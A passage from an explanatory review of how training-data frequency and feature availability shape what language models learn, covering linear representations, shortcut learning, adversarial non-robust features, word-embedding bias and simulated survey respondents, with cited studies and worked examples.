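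Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the argument to categories. They used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in this hierarchy occur together more often. For an idealised tree of words, they proved that the leading directions separate broad categories first and finer ones later, such as animals from plants before birds from fish. They found the same pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. If this account is right, a model can represent a hierarchy of categories without a special mechanism for handling them.

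Other work tries to extend the theory. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) replaces the table of word pairs with a table of contexts and the words that follow them, and again finds that the strength of the patterns determines the order in which a model learns them. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when related contexts develop similar representations even though they share no next words. Co-occurrence may therefore not be the only source of such structure.

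A concept may not have the same direction in every context. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied networks that learn the shape and colour of objects. They compared the direction from circle to square among red objects with the corresponding direction among blue ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way. For networks without nonlinear steps, they derived exactly how this similarity changes during training. Its final value depends on the structure of both the inputs and the target outputs. The lower the similarity, the more mistakes a probe trained on red objects makes on blue ones. An auditor should therefore not assume that a probe for hostility trained on news about one pair of countries will work for another.

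### A direction for frequency itself

Language models have an embedding for each token, which feeds the first layer and records how common the token is. In many open models, researchers can recover a direction that separates common tokens from rare ones. Adding this direction to the final activations of the smallest GPT-2 model shifts its output toward more common or rarer tokens, but only in amounts roughly ten times as large as other features usually require. The direction therefore seems to have little influence on the model's output.

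Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed the embeddings of the open models Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through 339 saved stages of training. Similarities of meaning settled early, within about 10,000 of Pythia's more than 140,000 training steps. Words close in frequency rank, rather than in raw count, kept moving closer together until the end of training. Only the hundred most common words lost all trace of their random starting embeddings. The researchers caution that they cannot fully separate frequency from grammatical function, since the most common words are mostly function words like "the" and "of".

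Two other studies support the link with frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that more frequent tokens tend to have embeddings that vary less during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 in text-generating models. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that frequent tokens depend mainly on the directions stretched most and least by the matrix that turns a model's final activation into scores for the next token.

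### How many mentions a fact needs

The most direct evidence from full language models concerns facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Given "France", a model goes through many nonlinear steps before it predicts "Paris". The researchers tested whether one linear formula can stand in for those steps:

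o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject ("France") at a middle layer, o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"), and W and b are the same for every country. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, then used the formula to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that work is the relation's causality score, and they treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity.

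The team also counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text. For OLMo, this meant searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. Across 24 relations, the average number of co-occurrences correlated strongly with the causality score (r = 0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations were nearly perfectly linear above roughly 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion weights) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, a relation that had passed the threshold was usually linear even early in training.

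A model can know a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but the causality score for that relation was 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together 21 times on average. An auditor who looks only for linear structure could therefore miss rare knowledge. Sparse autoencoders also tend to omit features that are rare in the text used to train them.

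These results are correlations. To show that more co-occurrences cause linear structure, researchers would have to retrain the same model on altered text, which Merullo and colleagues could not afford to do. The thresholds are based on three models, and smaller models may need more examples. The thresholds also use raw counts, whereas M*, the measure in the theory of word embeddings, is based on departure from chance. Both accounts can be right if M* determines what the embeddings approach during training and the counts determine how much training they receive, but the study did not test this.

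How far the thresholds apply to social or political associations is also uncertain. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because counts of word pairs are a poor measure of how often the idea is mentioned. The researchers left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, since "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". The association between border disputes and war is similarly loose.

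### Estimating the training data from the model

If frequency predicts linear structure, it should be possible to estimate frequency from that structure. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often a term appears in a corpus. Its inputs were how well the linear formula works for the term and the language model's accuracy and confidence. For relations the statistical model had not seen, about 70% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates from accuracy and confidence alone were little better than guessing the average.

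The method is meant to help people learn about corpora that developers keep secret. To test it, the team fitted it to OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J as though GPT-J's data were unknown. Those data are public, so the team could check the estimates. For objects, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 42% using only confidence and accuracy and 31% from guessing the average. When the team fitted the method to GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%.

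Individual estimates for GPT-J range from excellent to useless:

| Relation | Subject used | Term to count | Estimate | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark and country | Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Person and mother | Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Person and mother | Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |
| Star and constellation | Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

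The two estimates for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44, although they concern the same term in the same corpus. An auditor could detect this kind of instability by asking about several subjects, but would find the error for Boötes harder to notice without knowing the correct answer.

The method is weakest at estimating how often two terms appear together, which is what a study of bias most needs to know. An auditor might want to learn, for example, whether a secret corpus links border disputes with war. The method's co-occurrence estimates were barely better than guessing the average. On OLMo, 68% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 67% for the guess. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot use it on models they can only query.

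## Why some learned features dominate others

A model often represents several features that predict the same answer. In reports on border disputes, for example, a mention of troops, a history of war between the two states and a breakdown in talks may all be associated with violence. Any of them would help the model predict what comes next. Which one it relies on depends on how reliably each feature predicts the answer, how easily the model can extract it, how often it appears and when the model learns it.

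### Shortcuts and simplicity

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test examples resembling the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule, and an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source, could not have exposed the mistake.

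Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their input rather than complex ones. Paren (2026) points out in *Sometimes less is more* that this bias helps when the simple rule is the right one and does harm when it is a shortcut. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means. Some count the straight pieces in a decision boundary, some count the weights a network needs, and others measure the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

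In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two features. One indicated the correct label 90% of the time. The other did so 85% of the time, but its signal in the input was 64 times as large. Networks trained on this data relied on the larger signal more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Networks with no nonlinear layers showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

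*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as it correlates more strongly with the right answer.

### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives an early account of why language models rely on some features over others, based on BERT, GPT-2 and other models of that period. The paper starts with a case where BERT, after training on a standard inference dataset, treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labelled "entailment". BERT also had a better feature that it did not use, since a probe could recover who did what to whom from its activations more than 90% of the time.

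Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities, extractability and evidence, determine which features a model uses. Extractability is how easily a feature can be read from the model. They measured it by training a classifier on growing portions of the data and adding up its penalty on each new portion, −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct label. The total is the feature's description length in bits, which is shorter for features the classifier learns quickly. Evidence is the share of training examples in which the shortcut is present but the true feature is absent, so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

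They first tested the idea on a small network that labelled sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the true feature was whether it contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. A harder true feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which had a description length about a thousand times that of the shortcut. With this feature, the network kept making errors even when a large part of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

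The pattern also appeared in 20 datasets of English sentences, where models had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it was almost always right. The rank correlations were −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The researchers did not directly change how easy the features were to extract in the language models, so they could not show that this causes the difference in how many counterexamples a model needs.

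On this account, the word "troops" could dominate a model's predictions about disputes even if the model represents whether the two governments are still talking. The model would have to train on many reports of troops that never fired a shot before the word's relative influence weakened.

### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. With N training examples, the learner picks the rule p with the lowest total cost:

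cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A simple rule has a low L and a high D. The learner gives it up for a complex rule when N exceeds

(L_complex − L_simple) ÷ (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule "violence follows if the report mentions troops" takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per dispute, while a rule that weighs the whole situation takes 2,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The switch to the second rule comes at 5,000 disputes, when saving 0.4 bits per dispute has made up for its extra 2,000 bits of description. If the troops rule wasted only 0.3 bits per dispute, the switch would come at 10,000, because a more accurate shortcut takes more data to replace.

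Marty and colleagues tested the formula on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below or above five, and the digit's colour and a small watermark also helped predict the answer. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. More data did not always help, because with enough pictures the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark, which predicted the label better in the training data but would not do so elsewhere.

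The formula describes an ideal learner, and a real network may never find the better rule. Paren trained small networks on data with five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one feature that was always right. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits was odd. With 8,000 examples, the networks memorised the training set and mostly failed to use the reliable feature when it depended on ten or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples helped a feed-forward network, but a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, often did worse with them. In the same series of experiments, transformers were less sensitive than feed-forward networks to noise in the labels but more sensitive to the complexity of a feature. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.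 Parities are also much harder to learn than most patterns in text.

### From frequency to facts

Researchers can also track how features compete during training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France appears about three times as often in the corpus they used (211.5 million times against 67.3 million). A model could answer by choosing the name that appeared more often in its training data, by always choosing the first or last name in the question, or by comparing the areas. Choosing the more frequent name is a reasonable guess because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

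To find out which method a model was using, the researchers saved copies of it throughout training and fitted a logistic regression to the choices of each copy:

P(model chooses A) = σ(b + w₁ log(mentions of A ÷ mentions of B) + w₂ log(value of A ÷ value of B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. "Mentions" counts only the text the model had seen by that point, and "value" is the quantity in question, such as area. The constant b captures the effect of position. Because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, a fixed preference for one country could not be mistaken for a position effect. They then removed each of the three terms in turn and measured how many percentage points less accurately the regression predicted the model's choices. The dominant term at that stage was the one whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

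The researchers first trained models with 163 million weights on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. Models this small do not learn to compare countries from such text alone, so the researchers mixed in various amounts of synthetic sentences that state correct comparisons.

| Synthetic share of the text | Frequency | Position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
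| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Short phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | No phase | Within 1,000 steps |

The early reliance on frequency was almost the same in every case and had faded by step 1,000. The synthetic sentences determined what replaced it. Memorisation does not seem to explain the last row, because a model trained without a fifth of the country pairs did about as well on those pairs.

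In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. When the researchers instead selected text that mentions countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the model learned the correct comparison sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the data themselves.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. At the first saved stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency dominated in 15 of 18 versions of the task, which covered countries, American states, universities, films and people. Partial knowledge of the facts is unlikely to explain this, because eight of those 15 versions asked for the smaller quantity, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. When comparing countries' areas, the 32-billion-parameter model began to use the facts after about 400 billion tokens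 and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did, and kept choosing by position.

Later phases do not completely erase earlier ones. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequently mentioned country. Chan and colleagues suggest that in each phase a model uses whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn at that point, much as word2vec learns its broadest directions first. But they studied only one kind of question and could not alter the large models' training data.

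### When two features always agree

Sometimes the training data contain no evidence about which of two features is the right one. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They ran the same kind of test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which feature the model would use in 92% of the pairs left out of the calculation.

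Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore instead learn to detect something that accompanied the lies in its training examples. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards it. The work is exploratory because an AI system ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail.

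The team also trained linear probes on the model's activations, and these nearly always followed whichever feature changed the average activation more. Fine-tuned models followed that feature much less consistently, and a single planted word or symbol could influence them far more than its effect on the activations would suggest.

### Strongly represented and actually used

Lampinen and colleagues, whose measure of salience the first section introduced, studied networks that had to report two features separately. The features did not compete, because each had its own output. The input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature was the sum of four others, modulo 2:

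easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are ones, so knowing any single input doesn't help predict it. The trained network output both features correctly on every new example.

For a feature f, the measure of salience is:

R²_f = 1 − (average of ‖W_f f(I) − φ(I)‖²) ÷ (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

Here φ(I) is the activation for input I minus the average activation, and W_f f(I) is the best linear prediction of φ(I) from the feature's value. For example, an activation might have just two numbers, where the first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature then has an R² of 9/10 and the hard feature 1/10, even though each feature can be read without error from the sign of its number.

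In the real network, too, the easy feature took up far more of the variance. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Learning order explains part of the gap. When the researchers taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A second cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, which spreads the feature over several patterns of activation. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

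Prevalence also affected how much variance a feature took up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network's outputs were again perfectly accurate for all of them. This may be partly because a feature that is nearly always absent varies less.

The network represented the hard feature weakly but still used it fully. When the researchers pushed the activations along the feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy feature. This took a smaller push than reversing the answers about the easy feature, just as the second number in the two-number example needs a smaller change to switch sign.

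Auditors can easily miss features that account for little of the variance in a network's activations. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network remained perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and didn't recover until they kept at least four directions. Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because their training rewards them for reproducing the parts of an activation that vary most.

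A feature that is prominent after pretraining may have an advantage in later training, even if it played no larger part in the model's earlier answers. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a trained network's activations, using labels that an easy feature and a harder one predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. This bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In one set of image experiments, a widely used type of network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour first.

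### Whether rebalancing the data removes an association

If a model relies on a feature because of its training data, the obvious remedy is to change the data. Serrano and colleagues tried this in 2023 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, in the reweighting experiment from the first section. They aimed to make each of 3,866 words occur equally often with every label.

The table gives the average distance from balance before and after. The word pairs are a random sample of 200 per dataset. QNLI is another inference dataset, and the task in QQP is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

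| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the words made the pairs less balanced in all three datasets, which may be why models fine-tuned on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still showed the bias. Pretraining cannot be the whole reason, because networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed it. The fine-tuned QNLI models, however, had shown only weak signs of bias before the reweighting and showed none afterwards.

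Serrano and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety may be another cause. Giving a rare example extra weight makes it count for more but does not add variety. If only 13 sentence pairs combine "nobody" with an unusual label, the model trains on the same 13 pairs however heavily they are weighted. The experiments on Qwen3 fit this explanation, since the number of counterexamples mattered there and their share of the training data did not.

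Newer methods generate new examples instead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the word pairs most closely tied to one label and uses a language model to write examples that pair them with a conflicting label. This addresses the word pairs that Serrano and colleagues' weights left unbalanced, but more complex patterns could remain. *CoBA* (2025), which also generates text, cautions that examples written to counter one model's biases may not work for another.

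*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (O'Riordan, 2026) presents a method that changes the training process rather than the data. In one experiment, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's political lean on unrelated topics. Deleting the political feature from the activations could also remove information the model needs, so the method leaves the feature in place and prevents fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more.

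Rebalancing seems to have worked better in Chan and colleagues' experiment, where evening out the mentions of countries weakened the frequency phase. They changed one known feature and trained each model from the start, whereas Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of words at once. But selecting text that mentions every country equally often also changes its subjects, so it can contain less about American politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar. Chan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two changes.

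## Why learned regularities are often treated as useful

Many researchers doubt that the associations in a training corpus do more harm than good, and rebalancing the corpus makes sense only if they do. A model learns to link border disputes with war in the same way it learns to link Paris with France, and removing every such regularity from the text would leave the model nothing to learn.

### The cost of departing from the corpus

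In the invented example of reporting on disputes, 1% of disputes turn violent, but accounts of them fill 50/149, or about 34%, of the text because writers give them so much more space. Imagine two predictors that read this text and, whenever an account is about to reveal the outcome, estimate the chance of violence. One always answers with the share in the text and the other with the real rate. The penalty is −log p as before, here with natural logarithms, which give it in units called nats. The average penalties are:

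- share in the text: −(50/149) ln(50/149) − (99/149) ln(99/149) ≈ 0.64
- real rate: −(50/149) ln(0.01) − (99/149) ln(0.99) ≈ 1.55

The average penalty per prediction is 0.91 nats higher for the predictor that uses the real rate. Nearly all of its penalty comes from the violent accounts, which carry a penalty of 4.6 nats each. Since training lowers the average penalty, it would push the model away from the real rate and towards the share in the text.

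This argument is sound for fit to text, but it doesn't cover fit to the world. Scoring the same two predictors once on each actual dispute reverses their order, with an average penalty of 0.42 nats for the one that matches the text and 0.06 for the other.

A defender of the training objective could answer that a well-trained language model might learn both rates, because its predictions depend on context. If the corpus also contains a historian's table of how disputes ended, the model minimizes its loss by giving violence a high probability in a news report and a low one in the table. But this helps an official only if the question leads the model to use the rate from the table, and the pretraining loss does not ensure that.

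### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that do predict the right answer, though researchers had tended to regard the errors as malfunctions.

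Their definitions cover a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.

- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image

A useful, non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but an adversary can make it point to the wrong label. In standard training, only a feature's usefulness on ordinary images affects the loss, so the classifier isn't pushed to prefer features a person would look for, such as fur and ears.

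To test whether non-robust features are useful on their own, the researchers altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class. A picture that any person would still call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They chose each new class at random in one version of the experiment and gave every class one fixed replacement in the other, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

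| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because a classifier that had learned from the visible dogs would call every dog in the test a cat. The correct answers must therefore come from the patterns that people can't see.

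Among several responses published in the journal Distill, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) pointed out that the alterations could add a faint trace of a visible feature that matches the new label, which would inflate the result for random labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that the team had designed the version with fixed labels for this reason, since its visible features point firmly to the wrong answer.

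Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not involve useful features. Nakkiran searched for image alterations that fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. Standard alterations fooled a newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's. A classifier trained on relabelled images with Nakkiran's alterations got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for standard alterations. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can arise with or without useful features. They had meant to claim only that useful features cause some of the errors, so fixing malfunctions would not remove them all.

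In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged the description of non-robust features as "useful". They found that these features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image, and concluded that such features are closer to shortcuts tied to one training method.

The strongest evidence against relying on these features comes from changing the test conditions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained to resist small alterations, which rely mainly on robust features. Both were tested on clean medical images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over the classes.

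| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Training to resist alterations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9 | 72.6 |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Non-robust features therefore add about ten percentage points in familiar conditions and subtract 20 to 33 in unfamiliar ones. The gap was smaller on some of the other three datasets, and on one of them, chest X-rays for pneumonia, the robust classifier did no better on damaged images. The images were also tiny and the damage was artificial, so the figures may not apply when a model is actually used in a different hospital.

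Even on clean photographs, these features sometimes mislead. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and robust classifiers on 50,000 images. Depending on the pair of models, the ordinary classifier alone was right on 8 to 12% of the images, and the robust one alone on 4 to 5%. By this count, the ordinary classifier's extra features help about twice as often as they hurt. Fine detail seems to explain some of the ordinary classifier's errors, because blurring it away corrected about a third of the images that only the robust classifier had got right.

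These experiments all use image classifiers. Language models are similar in that their training loss also depends only on how well a pattern predicts, not on whether a person would consider it a good reason.

### Associations that record meaning and fact

Words provide a more direct case. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of a paper that *Science* published in 2017, tested GloVe, a type of word embedding similar to word2vec, trained on web text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how much faster people sort words when the pairing feels natural, such as flowers with pleasant words. In place of reaction times they used cosine similarity between embeddings. For a word w, a set of pleasant words A and a set of unpleasant words B:

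s(w) = (average similarity of w to A) − (average similarity of w to B)

The effect size for two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, is the difference between their average values of s divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words in both groups, and it cannot exceed 2.

| Comparison | People | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
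| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The numbers in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first column measures variation among people and the second measures variation among words. But the effects have the same direction in both columns, and the same was true of every other association in the psychological literature that the researchers looked for.

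The embeddings also contain accurate information about the world. Across 50 occupations, how close an occupation's name was to female words predicted the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women. Caliskan said the correlation was 90% in an interview for Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*. In a post for Princeton CITP, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora*, Narayanan concluded that "bias is meaning" and that removing bias from a model necessarily damages the information about language it contains.

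Hal Daumé III, a researcher in language processing, objected in the comments that this depends on an unusual definition of meaning, because being male is not part of what "doctor" means, even though most doctors may have been men. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, but conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far. Daumé's objection seems right. A model could lose the association between doctors and men and still use the word "doctor" correctly, although it would then hold less information about who worked as a doctor when the text was written.

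The correlation with employment figures is also weaker support than it looks. It shows that the embeddings rank occupations in roughly the right order, but it would be just as high if the embeddings exaggerated every difference by doubling each occupation's distance from an even split. Another commenter, Harald Korneliussen, noted that an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, since the words would appear together one more time.

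Both sides agree that the same calculation recovers an employment statistic, a harmless preference for flowers and a racial prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as bias that has harmful consequences, and argue that no algorithm can identify it from the text alone.

### Using a model's biases to simulate people

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, tried to put bias to work. They argued that a language model has many biases rather than one, because many kinds of people wrote its training text, and that a description of a person in the prompt can select among them. They call the degree to which a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in human groups its algorithmic fidelity. They set four criteria:

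- people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones
- readers can infer the described person's background from the answers
- the answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content
- the answers show the same relationships between ideas, background and behaviour as human data

To test GPT-3, the team wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a large American election survey, with details such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The model then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". The team calls the set of answers a silicon sample.

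The method includes a correction for unrepresentative training text. If B stands for a type of backstory, a candidate's share of the vote is

sum over all B of P(vote for the candidate | B) × P(B)

As an invented example, suppose young people wrote 80% of the text but make up 30% of voters, and the model estimates a candidate's support at 40% among the young and 60% among the old. Weighting the groups by their share of the text gives 44% support overall, while weighting them by their share of voters gives 54%. The survey supplies the right P(B), so the researchers can correct for who wrote the text without retraining the model. This does not fix errors in the first term, the model's estimate of how each group votes.

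For the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, the correlations between the simulated and reported votes were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. The last figure is notable because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included party and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote. Correlations were at least 0.99 for strong partisans. For independents who lean towards neither party, they were 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. The researchers note that such voters are hard for anyone to predict, but they are also the people pollsters would most want to learn something new about.

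Work from 2025 and 2026 has found more serious problems. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) points out that the original tests mainly compared totals within broad groups, which a sample can match while still getting the spread of opinion wrong. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey and found that they varied less than the real ones on every question. On average, their standard deviation was about 24% of the real figure. The highest was about 70%, on homosexuality, a contested issue in Singapore.

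A model can understate variation within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 inflated hostility between parties and between races about sevenfold. Both errors could arise if a model always gives the most common answer for the group in the prompt. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, the model's answers would show 100% and 0% support. This removes all variation within the groups and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100.

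Relationships between survey answers are also difficult to reproduce. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), neither detailed prompts nor fine-tuning has reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, and a simple statistical model that doesn't use a language model has matched the best simulated respondents. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 23 of 31 models gave answers at least as repeatable as those of real people who take a survey twice, but this consistency doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

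The method works for some purposes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products in which simulated customers ranked the products almost as reliably as real customers did on a second attempt. It also reports that results vary widely by question and country. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must establish validity separately for each procedure and use. This requirement is reasonable, but it removes much of the method's appeal, because checking a silicon sample requires some of the human answers it was supposed to replace.

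### What makes a regularity spurious

Critics of learned associations often call them spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it results from coincidence or a common cause, rather than from one thing causing the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows why this definition does not settle which regularities to keep. Bright nights and large tides go together because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious because the brightness does not cause the tides, yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

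They read 287 machine-learning papers and found that few use the causal definition. Many papers use more than one of the others.

| A correlation is acceptable if | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| it holds on new data | 126 | 44% |
| it is relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| it does no harm | 80 | 28% |
| a person would use it | 53 | 18% |
| it is causal | 12 | 4% |

These criteria can conflict. A programme that sorts photographs by hair colour may learn to use gender, because 95% of the blond people in a popular collection of celebrity photographs are women. This correlation involves a sensitive attribute and has nothing to do with hair as such, but Bell and Wang consider it unlikely to do much harm in itself. A hospital may want a tumour detector because it spots signs no doctor would notice, even though this means it fails the criterion of human-likeness.

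### When usefulness ends

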